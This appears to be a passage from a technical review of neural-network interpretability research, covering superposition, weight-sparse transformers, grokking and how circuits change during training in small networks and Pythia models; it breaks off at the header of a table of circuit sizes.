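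Several other experiments link dropout to redundancy, though they measure redundancy differently. In *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022) measured how much information about the next layer several neurons each provide on their own. Dropout raised this amount significantly in networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons. With dropout, networks that only had to copy one input kept working until more than half of their neurons were removed, but networks that computed "exclusive or" remained sensitive to the loss of neurons that carried information only in combination with others.

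*Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) grouped neurons by how similarly they function. Dropout made the groups much more distinct, while weight penalties had smaller effects. Proca and colleagues interpret the result as further evidence of redundancy, although distinct groups aren't necessarily groups of duplicates. *RED* (2021) describes a more direct test, a compression method that merges redundant neurons. In ResNet-56, an image classifier, dropout increased the share of parameters that merging could remove, although the amount varied considerably between runs. This surprised the researchers, who had thought dropout might reduce redundancy.

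Copies also take up neurons that could carry something else. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), researchers trained networks with 16 to 128 hidden neurons on three tasks at once, each of which was to determine whether the number of 1s among four binary inputs is odd or even. Dropout reduced the estimated number of features by up to half. The researchers propose that each feature needed several neurons to survive dropout, which left room for fewer features. Wider networks were less sensitive to dropout, as expected if features compete for a limited number of neurons.

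## How limited width makes one neuron carry several features

A network with more features than neurons must either leave some features out or store several in overlapping directions, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* uses very small networks to show when each happens.

### Squeezing features through a bottleneck

The toy network takes *n* numbers, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, passes them through a hidden layer of only *m* numbers, and has to return the original *n*. Each input stands for one feature. It is zero with probability *S*, the feature's sparsity, and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1.

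Each feature has a direction **W**ᵢ, which is a list of *m* weights. The hidden layer adds up these directions, each multiplied by the feature's value:

**h** = *x*₁**W**₁ + *x*₂**W**₂ + … + *x*ₙ**W**ₙ

To read a feature back, the network multiplies **h** by the same direction entry by entry, adds up the products and a bias *b*ᵢ, and applies a ReLU:

*x*′ᵢ = ReLU(**W**ᵢ · **h** + *b*ᵢ)

The loss is the average of *I*₁(*x*₁ − *x*′₁)² + *I*₂(*x*₂ − *x*′₂)² + …, where *I*ᵢ is the importance of feature *i*, so an error on a more important feature increases the loss more.

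Suppose a network must represent two features with only one hidden number. It can give the first feature a weight of 1 and drop the second, always returning the second's average value. Or it can use weights of 1 and −1, so that the hidden number is *x*₁ − *x*₂. If only *x*₁ is active, the hidden number is positive and the first output is correct, while the ReLU sets the second to zero. If only *x*₂ is active, the hidden number is negative, so the second output is correct and the first is zero. Errors arise only when both features are active. With values of 0.8 and 0.3, the hidden number is 0.5 and the outputs are 0.5 and 0.

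For two equally important features, each active with probability *p* = 1 − *S*, the losses are *p*/3 − *p*²/4 for dropping one and *p*²/3 for storing both:

| Chance that a feature is active | Loss if one is dropped | Loss if both share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.098 | 0.270 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |

Sharing a neuron works better for sparse features because they are rarely active at the same time. If two features are each active half the time, the second is worth storing only if it is at least two-thirds as important as the first. If they are each active a tenth of the time, it needs to be only about 6 per cent as important. In the trained networks, the change from storing one feature to storing both was sharp.

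In the best-known example, a network represents five features of differing importance in two hidden dimensions. When the features are always active, the network stores the two most important ones at right angles and drops the rest. At 80 per cent sparsity, it stores four features in two opposite pairs. At 90 per cent, it stores all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart. With directions of length 1 and zero biases, activating only feature 1, at a value of 1, gives outputs of 1, 0.31, 0, 0 and 0.31. The third and fourth outputs would be −0.81 from interference, but the ReLU sets them to zero. A slight negative bias reduces the two false readings of 0.31, and the directions in the trained network are slightly longer than 1 to compensate.

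If features 1 and 3 are both active, the outputs are 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, 0 and 0, so the largest output is for feature 2, which is inactive. Two or more of the five features are active on only 8 per cent of inputs at 90 per cent sparsity, compared with 81 per cent at 50 per cent sparsity.

### A feature's share of a dimension

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure how much of a dimension each feature gets. They call this the feature's capacity, which is narrower than the capacity of a whole network:

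*C*ᵢ = (**W**ᵢ · **W**ᵢ)² / [(**W**ᵢ · **W**₁)² + (**W**ᵢ · **W**₂)² + … + (**W**ᵢ · **W**ₙ)²]

The numerator depends on the length of the feature's own direction, and the denominator also counts its overlap with every other feature. Two features with weights of 1 and −1 in one dimension each have a capacity of 1 / (1 + 1) = 1/2. With weights of 2 and −1, the first has a capacity of 16 / (16 + 4) = 0.8 and the second has 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. If the second weight is zero, the capacities are 1 and 0. Each of the five features in the regular pentagon has a capacity of 2/5, for a total of 2. The total can never exceed the number of dimensions.

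Training that minimises the loss divides this total according to how much the loss would fall if each feature got a little more. That benefit is the same for all features that share a dimension. A feature gets a dimension to itself if its benefit would still be higher than theirs once it had the full dimension, and it gets nothing if its benefit would be lower than theirs even for its first small share.

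Scherlis and colleagues solve this exactly for a network that has to add up the squares of its inputs, each weighted by its importance. Whether features share dimensions depends on their kurtosis *k*, which is high if a feature is usually near zero and occasionally large. If *k* is 3 or less, no features share dimensions. If *k* is 11, features share dimensions when their importance is between one-fifth of a threshold and the threshold. More important features each get a full dimension, and less important ones get none. The threshold depends on how many dimensions are available.

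A feature can have a capacity of 1 without having its own neuron. In the earlier example, two features are spread over two neurons, one feature with weights of 0.8 and 0.6 and the other with weights of −0.6 and 0.8. Their directions are at right angles, so each feature has a capacity of 1, yet both neurons are polysemantic.

The basic toy network has no ReLU in its hidden layer, so rotating all the feature directions together leaves its outputs unchanged, and nothing makes features align with single neurons. A second version has a ReLU on each of five hidden neurons and receives ten features. If the features are active at least half the time, each neuron carries one feature. If they are somewhat sparser, the three most important features each have their own neuron and the next three share the remaining two. If they are active 4 per cent of the time or less, each feature corresponds to one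 of the ten possible pairs of neurons. These results come from the best of 1,000 training runs at each level of sparsity, although typical runs often gave similar results.

### Checking a citation about copied neurons

The paper by He and colleagues cites *Toy Models of Superposition* for the claim that limited width or a penalty discourages duplicate neurons, and for the idea that polysemantic neurons split as a network grows, which eventually leaves room for duplicates.

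The cited paper supports some of this. It shows that features often don't line up with neurons, and it argues that a large enough network should eventually give any particular feature its own neuron, as long as features differ in importance. But it adds that even arbitrarily large networks can keep many features in superposition. It doesn't show neurons splitting as a network grows. In the paper, doubling the hidden dimensions of a network with far more features than dimensions doubled the number of stored features, so the extra room went to new features.

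In the paper's network with five neurons and ten sparse features, the shortage of neurons led to every feature being spread over two neurons. The paper therefore does not support the claim that a shortage discourages using several neurons per feature. Its main text also includes no experiment in which spare neurons become duplicates.

The evidence on penalties is also indirect. An L1 penalty on the hidden layer's activations removes superposition from the toy networks but raises their loss. He and colleagues penalised weights instead, and their circuit lost connections that shared one calculation, rather than overlaps between unrelated features. They also describe the findings they cite as observations in language models, but those findings came from experiments on small networks with artificial data.

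Their claim may still be true of their own network. It has far more neurons than quantities to represent, so it has little need for superposition, and copying neurons does increase an L1 penalty on weights. But that argument depends on the added penalty, not on the toy models.

### How overlapping features distort a circuit

Suppose each of the ten features in the five-neuron network serves a different task, and one task depends only on the feature carried by neurons A and B. Six of the other nine features also use A or B, so a circuit made of whole neurons for this task would share a neuron with the circuits for those six tasks, even if the tasks had nothing in common. Shared neurons are therefore weak evidence that two tasks share a calculation.

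Overlap can also make a circuit larger, because other neurons may have to cancel the interference. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes such a pattern in networks trained to output absolute values. For example, a neuron receives feature 1 with a weight of 2 and feature 2 with a weight of −1/2, and feeds their two outputs with weights of 1/2 and 2:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Neuron | Added to output 1 | Added to output 2 |
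|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 (correct) |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 (correct) | 4 (should be 0) |

A second neuron suppresses output 2 in the second case. The circuit for feature 2 needs this neuron only if feature 1 is sometimes active in the test inputs, so the circuit's measured size depends on which unrelated features appear in those inputs.

The connections become harder to interpret. In the pentagon, activating feature 1 adds 0.31 to the output for feature 2, although the features are unrelated. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) use the term "interference weights" for weights that reflect such overlap. They consider these weights a central obstacle to moving from explanations of single examples to circuits that describe a model's behaviour in general.

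### How superposition forms during training

Researchers know less about how superposition develops than about its final form. *Toy Models of Superposition* follows a network during training whose features all end up in opposite pairs. Some features swap places as their shares of a dimension jump from one value to another. The loss drops at the same moments, very slightly at one jump and more at another.

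In a second network, the hidden layer has three dimensions and there are six features, split into two groups of three. Features in the same group tend to be active together. The feature directions pass through several distinct arrangements, each visible as a stage in the loss curve, and end up pointing to the corners of an octahedron. The network learns a simpler linear solution before it reaches the octahedron.

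The paper leaves open whether superposition usually appears early or only once fitting more features becomes difficult. It also says that its findings about training may not apply to real networks. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) finds that weight decay changes the degree of superposition in toy models, so the answer probably depends on the training settings as well as width.

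If similar jumps occur in larger networks, features could move between neurons while performance on a task barely changes. A circuit made of neurons would then differ between two checkpoints, even if the network still used the same features in the same way.

### A hard limit on non-zero weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI limited the number of non-zero weights in a network in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). Unlike narrowing a network, this leaves room for many neurons but gives each one few connections. The team expected the limit to discourage the network from spreading one concept over more neurons than it needs, which is close to He and colleagues' claim.

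They trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After every update, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, by absolute value, and set the rest to zero. With a limit of two weights, for example, a matrix containing 0.9, −0.4, 0.1 and 0.05 would keep 0.9 and −0.4. A weight set to zero still receives updates, so it can become non-zero again if an update makes it large enough. Training starts with all weights available, and the number kept usually falls steadily over the first half of the run. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero at the end.

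Gao and colleagues then extracted circuits for 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. They used learned masks that switch on or off individual neurons, attention channels, and reads from and writes to the residual stream. Components outside the circuit stay fixed at their average activation over the training text. A circuit's size is the number of non-zero weights between its components.

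At any given task loss, the circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits from a dense network (one without the limit) with the same overall loss on Python code. Removing the circuits severely damaged performance, so they were necessary as well as sufficient under this form of ablation. Part of the sixteenfold difference arises because the masks remove whole components rather than individual connections, so in a dense network nearly every possible connection between the surviving components counts. Removing individual connections might have narrowed the gap.

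The smallest circuits are simple enough to read in full. The one for quotation marks has 12 components and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head later finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. A circuit for closing nested lists averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. The researchers correctly predicted from this averaging that the full network would fail on long nested lists, because the extra items dilute the signal.

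Even a strict limit leaves some overlap and duplication. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts are often spread over several components that also do other work. To simplify the list circuit, the researchers had to remove a few apparently redundant components by hand and rescale others to compensate, which they warn can hide superposition. The circuits also fail a stricter test that replaces each supposedly irrelevant activation with its value on a random text instead of its average.

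### What the limit costs and what widening does

With the total number of weights fixed, allowing fewer non-zero weights gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the network while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed gives smaller circuits and better predictions. In a wider network, the non-zero weights can be placed among more possible connections, and each neuron has fewer of them on average. For example, 1,000 non-zero input weights average ten per neuron across 100 neurons and two per neuron across 500.

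Because of this limit, sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense networks of similar ability. Graphics chips multiply large blocks of numbers efficiently, but they can't easily skip zeros scattered through a matrix. In their 2026 review, Barez and colleagues still list the extra compute as a problem, along with the difficulty of keeping networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

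Gao and colleagues report that training on more text improved the network's predictions but generally made the extracted circuits larger, the opposite of what happened in the shortest-path network. They don't explain why, but a language model may keep learning new features, while the shortest-path network had only one calculation to refine. They compared separate runs of different lengths, so the result doesn't show how a circuit changes within one run. Checkpoints from a single run would raise another problem, because the limit on weights tightens during the first half of training, and a circuit could shrink simply because the schedule removed its weights.

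Circuits for 20 chosen tasks also leave most of a network unexamined. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, therefore tested single weights without choosing a task first. They set one weight to zero, found where the network's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75 per cent of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25 per cent.

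On new text, 15 per cent of the sampled non-zero weights in a sparse network from Gao and colleagues reliably passed the test. The figure was 9.6 per cent for another sparse network, trained on simple stories, 1.5 per cent for a dense network with the same architecture, and 0.4 per cent for Pythia-70M, a dense language model. The test covered only weights in the blocks of neurons, not in attention heads. Sparse training therefore makes single weights much easier to describe, but most non-zero weights still have no short description that holds up on new text.

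## When a general circuit replaces a memorising one

The shortest-path circuit already worked on new graphs before it shrank from 73 connections to 10. In grokking, by contrast, a network first fits its training data with a circuit that fails on other data, and a circuit that works on both takes over much later. Regularisation then helps determine which of the two circuits remains, as well as trimming connections.

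### Adding numbers on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. Given two numbers from 0 to 112, the network has to return their sum, minus 113 if the sum is larger than 112, so 100 and 50 give 37. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs for 40,000 epochs. The learning rate was the same as in the shortest-path experiments, but the weight decay coefficient was 1, a hundred times as large. With these settings, a weight that receives no other updates halves about every 700 epochs.

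The trained network represents numbers as angles on a circle. For a frequency *k*, the number *a* has the angle:

*wa*, where *w* = *k* × 360° / 113

The first layer supplies the sine and cosine of this angle for each input. The attention heads and neurons then combine them using a standard identity:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)·cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)·sin(*wb*)

A similar identity gives the sine. Adding 113 to a number only adds full turns, so 150 and 37 have the same angle and the sum wraps around automatically. For each possible answer *c*, the last layer calculates:

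cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

This reaches its maximum of 1 only if *c* is the correct answer.

A single frequency barely separates the correct answer from some wrong ones. With *k* = 14, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn of 113. The network therefore adds the scores from five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would total 5 and the answer off by 8 would total about 1.4.

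Nanda and colleagues found that 433 of the 512 neurons each respond mainly to one frequency. Removing any of the five key frequencies from the network's outputs clearly raised the loss, while removing everything except the key frequencies lowered it by 70 per cent. These tests filter the outputs of the whole network, so they show which frequencies carry the answer but not which connections would be enough on their own.

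### Restricted and excluded loss

The same filters also work on checkpoints. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the key frequencies and a constant contribute to the outputs, and it falls as the general solution forms. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training data when the key frequencies are removed. It stays low as long as the network relies on memorised answers, because these are spread over many frequencies.

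Nanda and colleagues used the two measures to divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Low | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

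The sum of the squared weights falls during circuit formation and more sharply during cleanup. So the general solution grows for thousands of epochs before test performance improves.

Gradual growth of the general circuit can produce a sudden improvement. Suppose this circuit adds *G* to the correct answer's score for every pair. The memorising circuit adds *M* to the correct answer's score for training pairs, but to a wrong answer's score for unseen pairs.

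| *G* | *M* | Lead of the correct answer, training pair | Lead of the correct answer, unseen pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | −10 |
| 4 | 6 | 10 | −2 |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

When *G* overtakes *M*, the model's answers on unseen pairs change from wrong to right, while its answers on the training pairs stay the same. Restricted loss would depend only on *G* and excluded loss only on *M*, so both would show the shift before the answers changed.

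Researchers need the final frequencies to calculate restricted loss, so it is a form of backward tracing and, like other forms, can date a general solution later than it actually formed.

### Why memorising costs more as the data grow

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains why weight decay favors the general circuit. The main part of the paper's training loss is cross-entropy, which is low when the correct answer scores much higher than the others. Even when every training answer is correct, a larger lead lowers the loss slightly, so cross-entropy pushes the weights up while weight decay pushes them down. A circuit is efficient if it produces a large lead with small weights. When two circuits both fit the training data, strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other lowers the total loss.

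Grokking also requires the more efficient circuit to be learned more slowly. Varma and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two fixed tables of answers, each with an adjustable strength. The general table was correct for all inputs, and the other was correct only for the training data. When the general table was more efficient but learned more slowly, test loss fell after a delay. When it was less efficient, its strength never grew. When both tables were learned equally quickly, test loss fell along with training loss.

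A memorising circuit has to store almost every new training example, while a general circuit already gives the right answer. Suppose the general circuit always needs weights with a total length of 30 to produce a lead of 10, and that for the same lead the memorising circuit needs a length of 20 for 1,000 examples, 30 for 2,000 and 40 for 3,000. The memorising circuit needs a shorter length until the dataset reaches 2,000 examples, after which the general circuit does. Varma and colleagues call this crossover point the critical dataset size.

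Separate experiments tested how the weight size each solution needs changes with the size of the dataset. As the dataset grew, networks trained on random answers, which can only be memorised, needed larger weights to produce the same lead. Networks that relied almost entirely on the trigonometric solution did not, although the size of the weights they needed varied considerably between random seeds.

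The theory also led to two new predictions. One is that a network that has already grokked should lose its general solution if it continues training on fewer examples than the critical size, because memorising becomes more efficient again. Varma and colleagues call this *ungrokking*, and tested it by training networks on all pairs, then on only a subset. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell from very high to near zero. This threshold was the same for every strength of weight decay they tried, as they had predicted, since the strength doesn't change which circuit is more efficient. Networks usually forget when they are trained on new material, but here the researchers only removed examples. Ungrokking is stronger evidence for the theory than the order of events in one run, because the researchers changed the training data and got the result they had predicted.

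The second prediction is *semi-grokking*. When a dataset is near the critical size, the two circuits might coexist, so that test accuracy rises late and only part of the way. The theory allows this but doesn't require it. Of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training pairs, at least six ended in semi-grokking, and one example reached 83 per cent test accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for a long time, sometimes millions of epochs, before generalising fully.

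### A few growing neurons among a thousand

Researchers studying modular addition described competing solutions in terms of frequencies or total weight. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, instead followed individual neurons. Their network has 1,000 ReLU neurons and receives 40 inputs, each 1 or −1. The correct output is the product of three of these inputs, a task called sparse parity, and the network has to learn which three from 1,000 training examples. They trained it with weight decay.

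At each stage of training, the researchers removed as many neurons as they could without changing any of the full network's predictions, starting with those with the smallest input weights. The remaining group shrank by orders of magnitude when test performance jumped. In five runs, the final groups had 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons.

The neurons in the final group had about the same average weight length as the others until shortly before the jump. Then their weights grew rapidly while the other neurons' weights slowly decayed. The neurons that had dominated during memorisation grew slightly at first, then shrank. At the jump, the final group began to reproduce the full network's test predictions when run alone, while the remaining neurons became worse at doing so.

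Eight neurons can solve the task, with one neuron for each combination of three inputs. Merrill and colleagues also constructed a solution with six. Four neurons are enough in principle, but none of the runs found a four-neuron solution.

The number of neurons left also depends on the training procedure. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks on addition modulo 31 and measured how evenly the output weights were spread over a layer of 256 neurons. If *a*ⱼ is the length of neuron *j*'s output weights, the effective number of neurons is:

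(sum of all *a*ⱼ)² / (sum of all *a*ⱼ²)

Four neurons with lengths 1, 1, 0 and 0 give an effective number of 2² / 2 = 2. In the standard runs, the effective number was about 255 when the network first fitted its training data. It had fallen to between about 150 and 170 by the time test accuracy reached 95 per cent, and it changed little afterwards.

The network did not have to concentrate the computation in order to generalise. Sager and colleagues showed this by rescaling the gradients so that every neuron received a learning signal of equal size. These networks also grokked and learned the same trigonometric method, but they used about 254 effective neurons, compared with 154 in the standard runs. Their average test accuracy was slightly lower, at 97.6 per cent instead of 99.8.

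Neurons faded because of how weight decay interacts with the optimizer. In the standard runs, the decay term was added to the gradient before Adam rescaled the total. When a neuron had a weak learning signal, decay dominated its update and its weights shrank toward zero. Weight decay can therefore remove neurons even where duplicate neurons add nothing to the L2 penalty. A drop in the number of active neurons is consistent with the network changing its method but isn't evidence that it did.

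### Competition within the general solution

General solutions can also compete with each other. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, studied addition modulo 59, which allows 29 frequencies. All of them are present in the random starting weights, but usually only three to five survive training.

Frequencies that start stronger survive more often, with a correlation of 0.85. To test whether initial strength matters in itself, Ding and colleagues altered one frequency in the starting weights. It survived in nearly every run when they made it much stronger than the others, but rarely when they made it much weaker. Frequencies that grew more, or shrank less, in the first few steps also survived more often. A simple classifier using both strength and early growth separated survivors from the rest with 83.8 per cent accuracy.

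Increasing capacity by representing each input with more numbers, from 16 up to 128, left more frequencies at the end of training. Stronger weight decay generally left fewer. With no weight decay, all 29 remained, but the network failed to generalise. Since every frequency encodes the same sum, the extra ones are a kind of redundancy. These experiments are therefore more direct evidence than *Toy Models of Superposition* that limited width and penalties reduce redundancy, although here the redundant parts are frequencies and not copies of a neuron.

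The surviving frequencies also depend on each other. In a trained network, one frequency alone could not do the task, two still gave a high loss, and three brought the loss close to zero. But two were enough when Ding and colleagues started training with only the two strongest frequencies from an earlier run. When training started with two random frequencies, the network had difficulty and ended with at least three, including some that had started at zero.

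Which parts form, and in what order, can vary between runs, so one run's checkpoints may not show the sequence in another. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) showed that the trigonometric method is a special case of a method for combining elements of any finite group, such as the ways to reorder five objects. In one network trained on reorderings, the component that tracks whether a reordering takes an odd or even number of swaps formed around epoch 250. A second component, which contributes more to the final output, formed around epoch 50,000. Other random seeds produced different combinations of components in different orders.

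Frequencies can also compete inside a single neuron. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a network of 512 neurons trained on addition modulo 23. Each neuron starts as a random mixture of all 11 frequencies. They all grow during memorisation, but one usually outgrows the rest, helped by a large initial strength and by close alignment between its input and output weights. Weight decay then removes the others, while the leading frequency keeps growing and test loss drops sharply. From about step 10,000, weight decay dominates and slowly brings test accuracy close to 100 per cent.

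On this account, the memorising solution is a noisy version of the general one and uses the same neurons. Even before grokking, the network does more than memorise, since it answers an unseen pair correctly if the training data contained the same two numbers in the opposite order. Merrill and colleagues found the same in transformers trained on addition.

### A heuristic left over from early training

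A general circuit can take over on familiar data without eliminating an earlier one. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. The "yes" strings were properly nested, such as "(())", and the "no" strings had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a model could succeed by either checking the nesting or comparing the two counts. To find out which rule each model had learned, the researchers tested it on strings such as "())(", which have equal counts but aren't properly nested.

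Some models followed neither rule on these strings. They answered "yes" if the first symbol was an opening parenthesis and "no" otherwise. On familiar data, this heuristic would get every "yes" string right but only half of the "no" strings, yet all 270 models scored at least 99 per cent on that data. These models must therefore have used a more accurate method on familiar strings and this heuristic only on unfamiliar ones.

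This happened in 18 of the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay, but in none of the deeper models and none of the 60 one-layer models trained with weight decay, which all compared the counts. Many of the one-layer models trained without weight decay that ended up comparing counts also seemed to pass through a first-symbol phase. At several intermediate checkpoints, their accuracy on unfamiliar strings was 55 per cent, the same as the heuristic gives, and where the researchers could check individual answers, these almost always followed the first symbol.

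Li and colleagues suggest that the heuristic comes from a *vestigial circuit*, one that the network needed early in training but no longer needs at the end. They infer this from the network's behaviour and did not extract the circuit. If they are right, a circuit search on familiar strings would probably miss it, because it has no detectable effect on the network's behaviour there.

Weight decay pushed one- and three-layer models towards comparing counts, but two-layer models towards checking the nesting. The solution that needs the smallest weights may depend on the architecture.

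### Grokking without weight decay

Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked only with some form of regularisation, but other networks grok without it. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their theory. They suggest that gradient descent favours efficient circuits even without a penalty, and that weight decay adds to this effect. If so, reducing weight decay would delay grokking but not always prevent it.

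More recent results fit this picture fairly well. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a network with about 12,000 parameters was trained on addition modulo 10. It grokked in 20 per cent of runs without weight decay, 27 per cent at a coefficient of 0.01, 90 per cent at 0.1 and none at 1.0, where the penalty prevented learning altogether. The useful range depends heavily on the set-up. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that a transformer trained with AdamW grokked fastest with a coefficient 5,000 times the best one for a simpler network trained with plain gradient descent.

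*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, a simple model generalises late even without weight decay. Regularisation can change the length of the delay, and it determines whether the model can reach a given level of test performance.

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) offers a different reason why weight decay often helps. Without it, the scores keep growing after the network has fitted its training data. Once the correct answer's score is about 20 higher than the others, the probability of a wrong answer is around two in a billion, so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it away when adding it to 1. The computed loss becomes exactly zero and learning stops. Weight decay prevents this by keeping the scores smaller, whether or not one circuit is more efficient than another.

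The same paper shows that simple networks can grok modular addition without weight decay and still end up with only a few strong frequencies. It calls this evidence superficial, but the result suggests that a sparse solution doesn't require a cleanup phase driven by weight decay. The paper also notes that L1 penalties can lead to grokking in some settings, although Nanda and colleagues consistently saw no grokking when they used L1 with transformers. The effect of L1 in the shortest-path experiments may therefore not carry over to these networks.

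Sager and colleagues found some evidence for the weight-decay account. They compared training rules that all fitted the training data, including some that replace the true gradient with a distorted signal. They measured how much weight remained in directions that don't affect the network's answers on the training data, since weight decay should remove that weight. The averages were between 5.3 and 8.5 for the rules that grokked, while the measure stayed between 26 and 135 for those that only memorised. However, the measure did not predict which runs of a single rule would grok.

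### Telling replacement from refinement

In refinement, a circuit that already works in general loses parts it can do without. In replacement, a circuit based on a different method takes over. Both can produce a series of shrinking circuits, so researchers need further tests:

| Test | Refinement | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Run the early circuit alone on unseen inputs | It works | It fails |
| Look for the final circuit's connections in the early circuit | Most are there | Few are there |
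| Remove the final circuit's connections at an early checkpoint | Performance drops | Training answers stay correct |
| Extract circuits midway, using training inputs | One circuit, partly reduced | Two different circuits that both work |

The second test is informative only if the early circuit is small. In the last test, a single search may return only one of the two circuits or a mixture of both, so researchers would have to remove the first circuit they find and search again.

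Midway through grokking, the memorising circuit still outweighs the general one, so the full network gives wrong answers on unseen inputs. A search for a circuit that reproduces the full network's behaviour on those inputs would therefore select the parts that cause the wrong answers. The search should instead test each candidate circuit against the correct answers to the task.

By the first test, the shortest-path circuit is a case of refinement. Sparse parity looks more like replacement, since the neurons that finally solved the task contributed little during memorisation. Modular addition is harder to classify. Restricted and excluded loss show that the network's answers came to depend on a different method, but not whether different neurons produced them. He, Wang and colleagues found that the neurons in their network stayed the same and only lost their weaker frequencies. To check for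 shared neurons in Nanda and colleagues' transformer, one could extract a circuit for the memorised answers and another for the general solution from a checkpoint at around epoch 5,000, then count the neurons that appear in both.

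## How circuits in language models change after a task is learned

Unlike the small networks in the previous sections, which each learned one or two tasks, a language model learns many tasks at once from ordinary text. Researchers rarely know the smallest circuit for any of these tasks. By studying checkpoints, they have found that circuits keep changing long after the model has learned the task. Some attention heads replace others, and the number of neurons involved can fall sharply and then rise again.

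### A stable method with changing parts

Tigges and colleagues extracted circuits from Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints across 300 billion tokens of training. They used four tasks: subject-verb agreement, the Mary-and-John task, choosing "he" or "she" to match an earlier name, and completing a range of years so that, for example, a war that began in 1732 doesn't end before 1732. All the models except the smallest reached about the same final performance on each task. Beyond a certain size, larger models didn't learn the tasks any faster.

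The attention heads in these circuits often changed function. In Pythia-160m, one head began to copy names to the end of the sentence after about 4 billion tokens of training, then suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head made the model more likely to predict the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this function towards the end of training, just as a third head was gaining it. The model's performance stayed steady throughout.

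To find out whether the model's method had changed too, Tigges and colleagues worked out how the fully trained Pythia-160m solves the Mary-and-John task. Some attention heads detect which name has occurred twice. A second group uses this to steer attention away from the repeated name. A third group then copies the other name or lowers the score of the repeated one.

They measured the importance of each step by ablating the relevant heads and dividing the effect by the effect of ablating everything that could have influenced that step. For example, if ablating the steering heads lowers the logit difference by 1.2, and ablating all the earlier heads lowers it by 2.0, the steering heads score 60 per cent. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the scores were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the last step. They stayed fairly steady while individual heads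 started and stopped contributing.

Tigges and colleagues concluded that we can learn a lot about earlier checkpoints from circuits found in finished models. But they tested this on only one task, and only once every type of head had appeared. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes an earlier stage of a similar naming task in Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. For a time, these models do worse than chance, because they have learned to copy the repeated name but can barely suppress it. The final circuit is therefore a poor guide to what controlled the model's answers at that stage.

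Tigges and colleagues found that larger models had larger circuits, but found no clear pattern in how a circuit's size changed during training. They counted each block of neurons as one component. A block in pythia-1b contains 8,192 neurons, so the count is the same whether a task depends on thousands of them or only a few.

### Counting the neurons for agreement

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* tracks the circuit for subject-verb agreement at the level of neurons, in pythia-1b and in ten training runs of pythia-410m with different random seeds. In a typical test, the model passes only if it rates the singular verb as more likely after "The guard near the doctors" and the plural verb as more likely after "The guards near the doctors".

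At steps 256 and 512, the models preferred singular verbs whatever the subject, so they passed almost none of the pairs. By step 2,000 of 143,000, pythia-1b passed 99.0 per cent of the pairs and the median pythia-410m run passed 96.9 per cent. By the end of training, these figures fell slightly to 94.8 and 91.7 per cent. The errors in the finished pythia-1b came from sentences in which the noun closest to the verb differs in number from the subject.

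The researchers measured the circuit's size with *k*₅₀, the smallest number of top-ranked neurons at the subject's position that are at least 50 per cent necessary and at least 50 per cent sufficient. They tested necessity by replacing the neurons' activations with averages, and sufficiency by swapping activations between paired sentences.

The table gives *k*₅₀ for pythia-1b and five of the ten smaller runs:

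| Run | Step 2,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
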